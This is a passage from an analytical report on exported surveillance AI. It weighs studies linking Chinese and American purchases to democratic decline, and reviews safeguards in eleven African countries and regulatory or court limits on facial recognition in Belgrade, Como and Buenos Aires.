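The estimated decline in elections is at least as large with American surveillance AI as with Chinese, but the American estimate has a much larger standard error. The same is true of the rise in imports during unrest, although the researchers may have counted American purchases slightly differently. They conclude that governments facing unrest turn to Chinese technology in particular, but the American figures are too imprecise to show this. A government that is tightening control may well buy from any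 willing seller, as selection predicts.

The case is also weaker for the systems most like Safe City packages. When the researchers counted only smart-city deals, the estimated decline in elections shrank to about 0.2, less than its standard error. They found that only one of the 21 countries with the most imports during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. If imports made no difference, a gap at least that large would happen by chance about one time in nine.

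### What happened after Huawei's projects

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by the political scientists Carter and Carter, studies what governments did after they received Chinese equipment. It uses AidData's records of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion in total. Communications, which includes telephone and internet networks as well as surveillance equipment, made up 90% of that value. The median project was worth $1.2 million, while Indonesia alone received $391 million.

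The Carters used scores from V-Dem's experts to measure four kinds of online repression: blocking websites, shutting down the internet, monitoring social media and arresting people for what they post. Their study is therefore only indirect evidence on street cameras.

A simple comparison of countries with and without Huawei projects would be misleading, because the recipients were poorer, more populous and closer to Beijing. The Carters used a generalised synthetic control, a method that estimates what would have happened to each recipient without the project. It has three steps:

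1. Take the countries with the same type of government that never had a Huawei project, and estimate the common trends behind changes in their repression scores.
2. Use the years before the project, at least five of them, to estimate how strongly each recipient responds to those trends.
3. Project the recipient's score forward as if the project had never happened. The gap between the actual and projected scores is the estimated effect.

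The equation behind this is

Yᵢₜ = βᵢₜTreatedᵢₜ + δXᵢₜ + λᵢfₜ + ε

Y is the repression score of country i in year t, and Treated becomes 1 once the country has had a project above a certain value. X contains other factors that might affect repression, such as protests, coups, elections and income. The common trends are f, and λ is the country's sensitivity to them. Suppose the trends raised repression by 0.4 in a typical country without a project, and one recipient's score had always moved half as much in response to them. The method would predict a rise of 0.2 for that recipient without the project. If its score actually rose by 0.6, the estimated effect of the project would be 0.4.

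The Carters tried several minimum project values. These are their results for projects of at least $1 million, with standard errors in brackets.

| Form of repression | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
| Arrests for online content | 0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) |

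All four kinds of repression increased in autocracies. Filtering rose by 0.4, about 18% of the difference between the average autocracy's score (0.94) and the average democracy's (−1.28). The Carters found no clear or consistent effect in democracies. They attribute the difference partly to governments' motives, since autocrats fear protests more than elections, and partly to the courts, journalists and civil society groups that restrain elected leaders.

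The contrast between autocracies and democracies is clearest for internet shutdowns and least clear for monitoring, the measure closest to what a Safe City system does. The estimated effect on monitoring in democracies is half that in autocracies, and the difference is smaller than the uncertainty around it. When Carter and Carter (2024), in *Online Appendix*, repeat the analysis with another widely used classification of governments, the effect on monitoring is larger in democracies (0.438) than in autocracies (0.255), though the democratic figure is quite imprecise. With a different statistical method, which the Carters consider less suitable, the effect on monitoring in autocracies almost disappears.

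A bigger problem is that a government may decide to tighten control and buy equipment at the same time. If a president decides in 2012 to silence his critics, orders a Huawei network and starts arresting bloggers, the synthetic control estimate will count the arrests as an effect of the Huawei project. The Carters checked that recipients were not diverging from their projected scores before the projects began, but that check can't detect a decision made in the same year. The evidence that governments buy surveillance AI during unrest makes such decisions quite likely.

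The Carters also tested whether other Chinese involvement had similar effects, in case V-Dem's experts saw a Chinese presence and assumed that repression had increased. They report no evidence of this. But in their appendix, large amounts of Chinese official finance were associated with more monitoring (0.309) and more arrests (0.186) in autocracies, and both estimates are more than twice their standard errors. The experts may have made that assumption, or close relations with Beijing may be associated with repression regardless of who supplies the equipment.

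### Courts and journalists

Among these studies, the Carters' work comes closest to examining safeguards. They tested whether Huawei projects had different effects in democracies with strong institutions than in those with weak ones, using V-Dem's scores for civil society, the rule of law, the legislature, elections and the treatment of journalists. Strong civil society, courts and media seemed to offer the most protection.

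For the rule of law, which V-Dem scores from 0 to 1, the appendix gives the effect on social media monitoring as

effect = 1.426 − 1.780 × rule of law

At a score of 0.6, the effect is 0.36, almost as large as the main estimate for autocracies, and it falls to zero at a score of about 0.8. The Carters call these results suggestive. They had to use the method they consider less suitable because a synthetic control can't handle this kind of question.

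If the pattern is right, it fits Valenciennes, where the law limited even free cameras. But the Carters scored a country's institutions in general, and a country can have good courts and still have no rule on who may search its camera footage. They also treated institutions as shaping the effect of a purchase, so their results can't show whether a cheap purchase weakened the institutions.

### Income and freedom

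Price would matter most to poorer governments, and there is some evidence that income matters as much as politics. CSIS counted Huawei agreements and concluded that a country's income predicted adoption about as well as its freedom rating, because 71% of the agreements were with middle-income countries and 71% were with countries rated partly free or not free.

Roughly half of all countries are middle-income, so such countries are clearly overrepresented among Huawei's customers. Freedom House rated about three in ten countries partly free in those years, and these countries had 44% of the agreements. It rated about a quarter not free, and these had 27%. Partly free countries were therefore overrepresented, as were Feldstein's swing states, while the most repressive countries were about as common among Huawei's customers as chance would predict. Since many partly free countries are also middle-income,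 these shares can't separate the two explanations.

Carter and Carter separated the effects of several country characteristics on the value of the Huawei projects they studied. More populous countries, poorer countries and countries with more Chinese aid received more. Excluding Indonesia, nearly 70% of the money went to autocracies, but a country's level of democracy made no difference once the Carters accounted for the other characteristics.

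This seems to contradict Beraja and colleagues, who found a political tilt and no link with aid. The two teams counted different things, which probably explains much of the contradiction. Every government needs telephone and internet networks, so a poor country's choice of Huawei may have little to do with politics. Facial recognition has narrower uses, and repressive governments have a particular reason to want it. The Huawei project records also come from a dataset of Chinese development finance, so they probably include few contracts that buyers paid for themselves, which makes a link with aid almost inevitable. A Safe City package contains both a network and surveillance software, so both patterns may apply to it.

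The Carters suggest that poorer countries are attracted by Huawei's lower prices. This is plausible, but they measured income, not price. A poor country may also choose Huawei for the credit or the convenience of a bundle, or because no other company has offered to build the system. Poor countries may also have fewer safeguards for reasons unrelated to the purchase, since regulators and auditors cost money.

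### What the data can't separate

None of these datasets contains both the price of a system and the safeguards that came with it.

| Source | What it counts | Information on price | Information on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldstein | 97 countries with the technology | None | None |
| Beraja and colleagues | 1,636 deals | Contract value for about 5% of deals | None |
| Carter and Carter | 153 Huawei projects | Value of each project, but not what a rival would have charged | General scores for courts, media and civil society |
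| CSIS | 73 Huawei agreements | None | None |

The sources also overlap. Beraja and colleagues started from Feldstein's citations, and CSIS used his index as one of its sources. If Feldstein overlooked a country or relied on a company's exaggerated press release, the mistake may appear in all three.

The studies best support selection, meaning that governments buy surveillance AI for political reasons. Less democratic governments are more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, they buy it when they face unrest, and some of them buy American systems while their elections deteriorate. Discounts aren't needed to explain these patterns. But these findings describe averages, and many buyers are democracies or partly free countries that may not want to escape oversight.

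The volume effect fits the findings on income. It would also explain why Huawei's customers are often poorer countries with close financial ties to China. To confirm the effect, a study would need to show that those countries would have bought nothing at a higher price.

Whether price competition erodes safeguards remains largely untested. In every dataset, a government that gave up an accuracy test for a discount looks the same as one that never wanted the test. Only a record of what each government asked for could distinguish them.

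Researchers could build part of such a record from Feldstein's sources, which he has published in an open library. For each of the 97 countries, they could note whether the government published its contract, assessed the system's impact or passed a law before switching it on. Prices would be harder to find because most contracts are secret. Loan terms would be easier because AidData has published some of them. The most practical test may therefore be to compare countries' rules before and after a cheap loan.

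## Safeguards in eleven African countries that bought

Comparing a country's rules before and after a purchase takes people who know the country, because the rules are scattered across constitutions, police acts and contracts that few outsiders have seen. The largest attempt in Africa is *Smart city surveillance in Africa* (2026), by the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) and the African Digital Rights Network, a group of 50 activists, analysts and academics. Tony Roberts of IDS and Wairagala Wakabi, who heads the Ugandan digital-policy organisation CIPESA, edited the study. Researchers with experience of each country covered Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

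The researchers studied systems that watch public places by recognising faces or number plates, not phone tapping or internet monitoring. Their sources included public accounts and court records. An earlier study of five countries by Roberts and his colleagues, *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Institute of Development Studies, 2023), pieced deals together from procurement notices, export licences and company press releases. These methods work well for finding laws, which are public, but much less well for finding out what a secret contract required of the supplier.

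Nyabiage reports in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* that Chinese companies had supplied all eleven governments. Because the study includes no country that bought only from non-Chinese suppliers or bought nothing, it can show which safeguards are missing but not whether Chinese supply removed them. Many of its researchers also campaign for digital rights, and they may have looked harder for abuse than for cases where the cameras helped catch criminals.

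### Two billion dollars and no impact assessments

The eleven governments have spent at least $2 billion, including over $470 million by Nigeria, $456 million by Mauritius and $219 million by Kenya. That is about $350 per person in Mauritius, $4 in Kenya and $2 in Nigeria.

According to Global Issues, the researchers say the true total must be higher because surveillance spending is often secret, they found no figures for two of the countries, and the public accounts of the other nine were incomplete. But "spent" is too strong a word for some of the money. The Mauritian figure is close to the total of the 20-year police leases, and if the researchers took it from there, most of it has been promised but not yet paid.

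Roberts has said the African market could reach $10 billion, according to ADF. That is roughly what all 55 African countries would spend if they averaged as much as the eleven. Only about 26 are known to have Chinese systems, finished or planned. If these averaged as much as the nine countries with figures, the total would be nearer $6 billion.

None of the eleven governments assessed the risks to human rights before it started, according to *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a summary of the study by the law firm CMS. Cost is unlikely to explain this, since even a $1 million assessment, a generous estimate, would have added less than 0.5% to Kenya's bill. The problem isn't limited to Africa. The French city of Valenciennes switched on its cameras before it had finished its assessment.

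### Four governments and their laws

Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Zimbabwe all have data-protection acts today. None had one much before it bought its cameras.

| Country | Supplier and year of the deal | Data-protection act |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | ZTE, 2010 | 2023 |
| Kenya | Huawei, with the phone company Safaricom, 2014 | 2019 |
| Zimbabwe | CloudWalk, 2018 | 2021 |
| Uganda | Huawei, 2019 | 2019 |

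The number of safeguard laws rose after the purchases, but the new acts are weak protection against the police. Kenya's and Nigeria's acts make exceptions for national security, and Uganda and Zimbabwe put their data regulators inside existing government technology and telecoms agencies. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* lists the absence of independent oversight bodies among the study's main findings. It adds that almost all the countries lack a specific law on street cameras, facial recognition or AI.

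### Kenya: somebody asked

In a chapter of Roberts and Mare's *Digital Surveillance in Africa* (2025), Judy Gitahi and Muthuri Kathure trace Kenyan surveillance back to the Special Branch, a police unit the British used to spy on Mau Mau rebels in the 1950s. Kenya kept the unit after independence in 1963, and its first two presidents used it against their critics. Officials were watching opponents without outside oversight about sixty years before Huawei cameras were installed in Nairobi.

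A series of terrorist attacks, including the 2013 massacre at Nairobi's Westgate shopping centre, prompted Kenya's government to turn to Huawei and Safaricom for surveillance technology, according to Domino Theory. Privacy was a constitutional right at the time, but Kenya had no data-protection act and no regulator to enforce one. Gitahi and Kathure found that the country still had no legal framework for acquiring surveillance technology when they wrote.

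Kenya is the clearest case in which people asked for safeguards before the cameras were installed. The legislature recommended postponing the installation, and the digital-rights group Access Now urged the government to follow that advice, hold a public consultation and have an independent expert assess the effect on human rights before going ahead. The cameras were installed in 2014 without the assessment.

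The citizens and legislators who asked for safeguards valued them more than the ministry did, in the terms of the two-offers example, but the ministry signed the contract. Price may not have affected its decision. After the Westgate attack, a minister who agreed to wait for an assessment risked another attack before the cameras were installed, and a more expensive supplier would have faced the same pressure to move quickly.

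In 2018 Kenya's government launched a broadband strategy that also served as the policy framework for smart-city technology, according to Jili's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)* (2022). The strategy came four years after the cameras and was meant to help install more. Kenya passed its data-protection act in 2019 and now has a data-protection commissioner. ICNL's *Regulation of Digital Surveillance and the Impact on Civil Society in Africa*, which covers the commissioner's office, nevertheless warns that without adequate safeguards, arbitrary surveillance could gravely threaten Kenyan civil society.

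Kenyan authorities used surveillance to monitor activists during the protests of 2024 and 2025, and unidentified people later abducted several of them, CMS reports. The street cameras can perform facial recognition, according to EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 5 of 6)*, but nobody has shown that they helped the abductors find their victims. Kenya's intelligence service also has direct access to the phone networks, Gitahi and Kathure write, and it is easier to find someone by locating their phone than by recognizing their face in a crowd.

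### Nigeria: a system that hardly worked

Of the eleven countries, Nigeria spent the most and has the largest network of smart cameras. The study's figure for its spending almost exactly matches the value of a $470 million contract the government gave ZTE in 2010 for a police communications network with cameras in Abuja and Lagos, so this contract probably makes up most of the total. Many of the cameras stopped working, and Nigerian legislators later held inquiries into what happened to the money.

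The country had no data-protection act until 13 years later. But the lack of legal limits was perhaps less harmful to the government than borrowing heavily for a system that then failed. Testing the equipment before accepting it would have served the police's own interest without restricting how they used it.

Carelessness or corruption seems to explain this better than erosion or selection. Saving $1 million on tests makes no sense if it puts $470 million at risk, and a government that wants to watch its opponents still wants cameras that work. iAfrica reports that the study raises doubts about both the effectiveness and the oversight of Nigeria's systems. A badly run purchase can lack both kinds of safeguard without anyone deciding to drop them.

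### Uganda and Zambia: the reports of spying

In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. The best-known target was Robert Kyagulanyi, the Ugandan singer and opposition leader who performs as Bobi Wine. According to Kisakye, a journalist at the Ugandan newspaper The Observer, a later report by the campaign group Unwanted Witness claims that Huawei-assisted hacking in 2018 gave the state access to Kyagulanyi's WhatsApp and Skype accounts.

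Huawei rejected the Journal's account as unfounded. It said that it had never engaged in hacking and that its code of conduct forbids staff from compromising the data of customers or users. The Journal found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew of the work or approved it, so the allegation concerns what employees on site did for a client. Unwanted Witness says that the hacking led to mass arrests before and after the 2021 election, but this is doubtful because the break-in happened three years earlier.

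The technicians allegedly broke into phones. No setting on a camera network would have prevented that, and no log in the command centre would have recorded it, so it is a mistake to use the story, as people often do, as an example of what Safe City cameras do.

Uganda also had a safeguard, a 2010 law that requires a judge's warrant to intercept communications. If the Journal was right, the officials either ignored the law or got a warrant, and in both cases the law failed to protect Kyagulanyi.

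Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, recounts from the same investigation that in 2017 Huawei invited Ugandan security officials to Algiers to study the city's video surveillance system. One of them admitted that they had "discussed hacking individuals in the opposition who can threaten national security". Two years later Uganda signed a $126 million contract with Huawei for cameras in Kampala and other cities. If the official was telling the truth, at least some of the buyers wanted surveillance of political opponents, rather than oversight, before any contract or price was offered.

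In the CIVICUS interview *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, Wakabi says that officials in Uganda and Zimbabwe use facial recognition to identify activists and protesters, sometimes after a protest has ended. His claim about Zimbabwe is stronger than the one in the IDS summary, in which government critics *fear* that the police are using the technology against them.

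### Zimbabwe: what the supplier asked of the buyer

Zimbabwe's government has publicly praised its purchase. Its spokesman, Nick Mangwana, said the country's ties with China had given it "one of Africa's most sophisticated crime-fighting tools", according to *The Rise of China's Surveillance* (2025), a post on the blog Awesome Capital, which republished an Epoch Times article. Zimbabwe's smart-city projects go beyond policing. *Smart Cities, Safe Citizens* (Matimbe, 2024) also covers a parking system in Bulawayo, the country's second-largest city.

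Zimbabwe already had few legal limits on surveillance. Its 2007 interception law let a minister rather than a judge issue warrants, and the country had no data-protection act until 2021.

The US Treasury says that Zimbabwe's deal with CloudWalk required the country to send images from its network to the company's offices in China, so that CloudWalk could train its software to recognise people with darker skin. The Treasury is hardly a neutral source on Chinese technology companies, and its statement doesn't establish how many images Zimbabwe sent. If the deal did include this term, the images were part of what CloudWalk received in exchange for its technology.

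Of the cases in the eleven countries, this comes closest to the trade that the erosion argument describes, in which a government gives up protection to get a better deal. Few companies had large sets of African faces, so the data would be worth money to CloudWalk, and it could afford to charge less. Whether it did is unknown. A government that placed almost no value on its citizens' privacy would have agreed to the term even without a discount.

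### Reasons for buying and the evidence on crime

Governments usually cite crime, terrorism, traffic and modernisation as reasons for buying the systems. Kenya and Nigeria face a serious threat from armed groups. The IDS researchers argue that Senegal and Zambia have no terrorist threat or serious crime problem to justify the systems. That judgement is harsh, since the mayor of any large city can reasonably want help with robbery and car theft, but the weaker threat does make the scale of the purchases harder to explain.

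The researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime in any of the eleven countries. Court records showed few prosecutions that relied on the footage. According to ADF, Roberts told the magazine Jeune Afrique that the team had not seen "any effort to measure their effectiveness" in any country, so evidence is lacking partly because the research has not been done.

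The few available figures come mostly from Huawei and its critics. Gitahi and Kathure write that Huawei claimed Safe City had cut crime in Nairobi and Mombasa but later retracted the claims. The national police reported a smaller fall in Nairobi than Huawei had claimed, and a rise in Mombasa. Huawei projected a 15% reduction in violent crime in Islamabad. Crime there fell in 2016, but by the end of 2018 it had risen by 33%, according to figures that Gagliardone takes from The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government.

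None of these figures can show whether cameras reduce crime. Crime rises and falls for many reasons, and cameras may raise the recorded rate by alerting officers to offences that nobody reported. A fair test would compare streets that have cameras with similar streets that don't, over the same months. Mauritius could have run one at almost no cost, because its police had cameras at some sites well before others.

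Some of the evidence of political use is weak. In Mozambique, cameras stand in areas where opposition support is concentrated. This could be targeting, but opposition parties often do best in cities, where any police force would put its cameras first. The review *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries* nevertheless finds evidence that some African governments have used Chinese technology to spy on opponents and arrest protesters.

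Facial recognition can harm people without leading to an arrest or even matching a face, if fear of being recognised keeps them from protesting. Yosr Jouini, who wrote the Algerian part of the study, notes that street protests drove political change in Algeria in 2019 and 2021 and warns that more cameras could deter future protests.

### Governments that shop around

Gagliardone, a media scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand, argues that African governments drive these purchases more than China does. He found little proof that Beijing wants to impose its own model of the internet. Chinese lenders have mostly financed what African governments asked for, with few questions, in both democratic Ghana and authoritarian Ethiopia.

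His main example is Ethiopia, which received $3.2 billion of the $6.8 billion in Chinese communications loans to Africa that researchers at Johns Hopkins University verified for 2000 to 2016. Yet the US National Security Agency was the first to train Ethiopia's intelligence services to tap online communications, in a programme that began in 2002. Ethiopia later bought spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team and from a firm based first in Britain and then in Germany, and gained access to the communications of journalists and opposition leaders abroad.

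Ethiopia's American and European tools evidently came without enough protection to prevent it from spying on journalists, which suggests that Chinese supply isn't the problem. However, spyware is a different product from a camera network, so the comparison is better evidence of whether Western sellers insist on safeguards than of the effect of a discount.

Kenya is a similar case. Besides Huawei's cameras, Gitahi and Kathure list internet-monitoring equipment from the American company Blue Coat, reported use of the Israeli spyware Pegasus, and a Japanese-funded project that brought Chinese facial recognition to the airports. A Kenyan political party also paid the British firm Cambridge Analytica $6 million to work on the 2017 election. No law on acquiring surveillance technology covered any of the state's purchases, whoever the seller was.

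Gagliardone accepts that Huawei and ZTE market their systems aggressively, that low prices have made them affordable to poorer governments, and that selling to governments regardless of their record threatens civil liberties. Chinese loans have also strengthened governments at the expense of private companies and civil society. *Chinese Surveillance Tools in Africa* (Jili, 2020) similarly argues that China's "no strings attached" policy favours the state over its citizens.

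As part of his evidence, Gagliardone wrote in 2020 that Ethiopia was opening up its press and telecoms under Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed despite extensive Chinese funding. In November of that year, war broke out in the northern Tigray region, and the government cut off the region's communications for long periods. The reversal doesn't weaken his main argument and may even support it, because the same Chinese-built network served a reforming government and then a repressive one.

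### When a new law makes things worse

Roberts and Wakabi recommend that governments pass specific laws on public surveillance before installing more systems. The laws should define permitted uses, limit how long suppliers can keep data and require a judge's approval for some kinds of monitoring. Independent bodies should oversee the systems, and people harmed by errors or abuse should have an easy way to complain. None of the eleven countries currently gives such people an adequate remedy, the editors write in a passage quoted in Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026).

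Jili warns that new laws could be dangerous. According to CMS, he argues that governments often legitimise surveillance through legislation that turns ordinary citizens into criminals. He thinks the harder problem is how a society balances security and liberty once the technology has become part of how the state works. In *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, Jili (2025) counts sixteen African governments that already use Huawei surveillance technology in their everyday operations.

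Jimmy Kainja writes in Roberts and Mare's book that security agents in Malawi have used the Electronic Transactions and Cyber Security Act of 2016 to arrest people who offended influential individuals and institutions. A law like that gives camera operators more people to look for. A police force with no surveillance law at least runs the risk that a court will find its cameras unlawful, and a badly written act can remove that risk.

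Yet Jili's warning applies to bad laws, and where no law governs the police, people are protected only while the courts are willing to fill the gap. His warning is a reason to read each act closely, and it makes counting laws before and after a cheap loan a poor test of safeguards. The count can also mislead because a government can easily pass a progressive data law and step up surveillance in the same year. *The signal we cannot ignore* (Global Voices, 2026) reports that Paradigm Initiative, an African digital-rights group, found in its latest annual review of 29 countries that a few had passed progressive data laws while many had stepped up surveillance and arrests.

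### What could have eroded

There is no public record of any of these eleven governments asking a supplier for an accuracy test, an audit or a tamper-proof log and then dropping the request to save money. Most of the contracts are secret, so this could have happened without becoming public. But none of the governments carried out even an impact assessment, which needs no supplier's consent, so it is unlikely that many of them bargained hard for the other safeguards.

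If the governments required almost nothing, cheap supply could not have lowered their requirements, but it could have removed a practical limit on surveillance that nobody had ever enacted. According to the 2023 study by the Institute of Development Studies, surveillance used to take so much labour and time that a state could watch only a limited number of people. If following one person around the clock takes ten officers, for example, a unit of 500 can follow only 50 people and has to choose them carefully. Software can compare every passing face with a list of 10,000.

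That limit protected people everywhere, including in countries with no privacy law. Through the volume effect, cheap cameras and credit weaken it faster in poor countries, where the police could not otherwise have afforded the equipment.

Cheap supply could also make safeguards harder to add later. Wakabi says that the loans make projects affordable in the short term but leave governments dependent on outside companies for maintenance, management and upgrades. A future government that wanted an independent log might have to ask Huawei to build it, at Huawei's price. A reforming government that tried to add protections and found them too expensive would be evidence of this delayed erosion.

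### Which safeguards are missing

If price competition explained the missing safeguards, the missing ones should be those that cost money. The researchers' findings for the eleven countries appear to fit this pattern.

| Safeguard | What it mainly costs | Finding in the eleven countries |
|---|---|---|
| Specific law on cameras or facial recognition | Discretion | Missing in almost all |
| Independent oversight | Discretion | Generally missing |
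| Human rights assessment before use | Discretion | None carried out |
| Open purchasing | Discretion | Opaque |
| Remedy for people harmed | Discretion | Inadequate in all |
| Measuring whether the system works | Money | No effort seen |
| Training for operators | Money | Usually part of the package |
| Accuracy tests and access logs | Money | Hardly any public information |

The safeguards that limit discretion cost little, yet they are missing almost everywhere. This fits selection far better than erosion. The eleven governments did not necessarily all set out to avoid oversight. Specific laws on facial recognition are rare in richer countries too, Britain has none for live use, and some ministers have probably never thought about oversight.

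Less is known about the safeguards that cost money, where price is most likely to have an effect. Gitahi and Kathure report that Jili has drawn attention to security flaws that could let hackers take control of the Hikvision cameras in central Nairobi. A buyer that paid for independent testing might have caught these flaws, but more expensive cameras can have them too. To find out whether cheaper systems have worse safeguards, engineers would have to inspect equipment from several suppliers in the same country, and no government has invited them to do so.

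Training is the only safeguard that buyers usually get, because suppliers include it in the package. If suppliers also included a tamper-proof log and automatic deletion, ministers who had never thought about oversight might well accept them and leave them switched on. The officials who discussed hacking in Algiers would presumably ask for them to be removed.

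## Where regulators or courts stopped or limited a system

A safeguard that a supplier builds into a system lasts only as long as the buyer wants it. In Belgrade, Como and Buenos Aires, the authorities wanted facial recognition, but a regulator or a court blocked its use. Huawei supplied Belgrade's system and the software in Buenos Aires was reportedly Russian, so regulators and courts could still restrict systems bought from abroad. Ecuador also bought a Chinese network, but faced almost no such restrictions.

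### Belgrade: Huawei's cameras and a missing law

Serbia's interior ministry signed a security contract with Huawei in about 2016. The total cost is not public, but critics put it at tens of millions of euros, according to Euronews (2021). Biometric Update's *Facial recognition vendor Huawei digs deeper into strategic Serbia* reports that Huawei has since opened a 5G development centre in Belgrade and signed a contract to use the state's data centre. There is no public evidence that Huawei discounted its cameras, though a company building that kind of relationship might well do so.

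SHARE Foundation's *New surveillance cameras in Belgrade* reports that the ministry refused to give the group an impact assessment, saying that the new data-protection law did not apply yet and that a separate law on police data governed the footage. The first reason soon ceased to apply. Article 54 of the new law, according to the digital-rights publication GISWatch, requires an assessment before the start of any data processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Because the duty depends on when the processing begins, signing the contract before the law applied did not exempt the ministry.

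The ministry then wrote an assessment. In November 2019 SHARE and two other Serbian groups published a detailed analysis, which found that the assessment failed the law's minimum requirements, starting with its methodology and structure. They asked the ministry to suspend the system (Belgrade Centre for Security Policy, *Serbia's MoI should suspend the introduction of smart video surveillance systems*, 2019). The data protection commissioner, Milan Marinović, who is independent of the ministry, published an opinion confirming their findings, according to SHARE Foundation's *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade*. He also rejected the ministry's second assessment, because it was not comprehensive enough, Euronews reports.

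The best evidence that Marinović's objection worked comes from the police. According to Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Biometrics in Belgrade*, a senior police official told parliament that facial recognition was not in use, partly because the commissioner had found no legal basis for processing biometric data. Marinović had relied on law that he considered inadequate to the risks of video surveillance.

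The ministry's remaining option was to change the law. In 2021 and 2022 it drafted police bills that would have given biometric surveillance a legal basis, but both times the government withdrew them after public criticism. Had parliament passed either one, the commissioner would have lost his main argument, and the police would not have needed to buy anything new.

The cameras stayed, and the police use them. RFE/RL reported that after street protests, people whom officers had never formally identified received fines by post. It saw dozens of the notices, which stated that video footage had identified the recipients. The ministry has denied using facial recognition, and the commissioner's inspection found that it had not used the software during the protests. Officers could have recognised some people by eye, particularly well-known activists. But an inspector depends on the system's logs,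 so the finding is only as reliable as those logs. Police use of the cameras in 2026 is poorly documented.

### Como: a city cannot authorise itself

Como, a small city in northern Italy, planned a video surveillance system with facial recognition for policing. In February 2020 the national data protection authority, the Garante, ruled that the city could not use it unless a national law authorised facial recognition and set limits and conditions. This requirement came from a 2016 European Union directive on police data, which Italy had implemented in 2018, as the law firm Portolano Cavallo's *Facial Recognition* explains. The directive largely extends European data protection principles to law enforcement, so the system's policing purpose did not exempt it.

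The city argued that the local security committee had authorised the cameras, according to a local headline linked in *Uso del riconoscimento facciale nelle città italiane* (Ferri, 2022). By then it had switched off the facial recognition. A committee of officials could approve cameras, but the Garante wanted parliament's approval for facial recognition. Its reasoning did not depend on the system's price or its maker's nationality.

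In July 2018 the Garante had raised no legal objection to SARI Enterprise, a police facial recognition system run by the interior ministry, but it reached the opposite conclusion on Como (RPLT, an Italian legal publication, compares the two). The national police were in a much stronger position because they had existing powers that Como's city government lacked.

Other cities still pursued facial recognition. In November 2022 the Garante halted the use of facial recognition and smart glasses and opened inquiries into two municipalities, including Lecce, which had announced a facial recognition system (Garante Privacy, *Videosorveglianza*). Ferri thought the inquiries would delay the projects and might end them. He considered such setbacks predictable when cities design surveillance without the consultation the law requires. In 2025 the Garante issued a decision about cameras in Milan after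 learning of them from a newspaper article (Garante Privacy, 2025). It has also ruled on boarding by facial recognition at Milan's Linate airport. Bottari and Currao (2026) use that case in *Riconoscimento facciale* to argue for a more harmonised legal framework.

This record should affect what Italian cities are willing to pay. A mayor who expects the Garante to block facial recognition gains nothing from getting it at half price, though the discount still makes the cameras cheaper.

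### Buenos Aires: a contract in six minutes

In 2019 the head of the Buenos Aires city government, Horacio Rodríguez Larreta, presented a facial recognition system that would look only for fugitives from justice. Abel's *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (2026) reports that the city had neither assessed the system beforehand nor consulted specialists. Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina's justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition* reports that a local company, Danaide, won the contract six minutes after the city put it out to tender. No rival could have prepared an offer in that time, so the tender was in effect a direct award and does not show whether the system was cheap.

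A judge who investigated could not find out who had supplied the software's algorithm. Biometric Update had reported in 2020 that it came from NtechLab, a Russian company, and Biometric Update's *Argentine judge demands answers on how police got irregular biometrics access* calls Danaide NtechLab's local partner. Danaide, which sold the system to the city, later said that it could not hand over information because it held only a commercial licence to another company's system. Costa's *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos* examines how such secrecy, and the city's freedom to contract as it did, conflict with the public's right to know.

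Abel describes how the system worked:

1. It took the identity numbers of wanted people from CONARC, the national list of fugitives.
2. It fetched their biometric data from RENAPER, the national register of persons.
3. It loaded the data into the search software and then the cameras, which raised alerts.

The whole sequence ran automatically and nobody monitored it. The 300 cameras covered areas including the three main railway stations and an underground network with more than 1.3 million passengers a day, according to Chatham House, a British research institute.

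Errors in the list of suspects proved as dangerous as errors in the software. The Japan Times (2024) reports that police arrested Guillermo Ibarrola at a railway station in 2019 for a robbery hundreds of miles away, in a place he had never visited. He spent a week in prison because he had the same name as a suspect, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. The camera may have recognised him correctly, since the error was in the record attached to his face. A clerk could have caught the error by checking the list against the court file, but an accuracy test of the algorithm would have missed it.

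According to the lawsuit described in Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023), 141 of the 1,648 people detained, about one in twelve, were not wanted for anything. That is a bad rate for arrests, though it is not comparable with the British rate of false alerts, which counts everyone who walks past a camera.

### From a lawsuit to a raid

The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), a small digital-rights organisation, sued the city through an *amparo*, a fast constitutional action that Argentine law allows associations to bring. The first court refused to suspend the system, but ODIA won on appeal and the case went to Judge Roberto Gallardo, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). He ordered the suspension in April 2022. The city had told the court that the system was not running, and the Buenos Aires court (2022) gave that as a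 reason why a suspension would not harm the public interest. The order therefore had no immediate effect on policing, but it prevented the city from switching the system back on.

Gallardo also ordered a raid on the city's security ministry and its monitoring centre. *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023), an account by CELS, a human rights organisation that joined the lawsuit, reports that the police had made almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people. A United Nations expert had already called the system disproportionate when it was meant to find about 40,000 people, and the police had looked up nearly 190 times that many. The investigators also found records of 15,459 people who were not on the list, and signs that someone had deleted hundreds of records.

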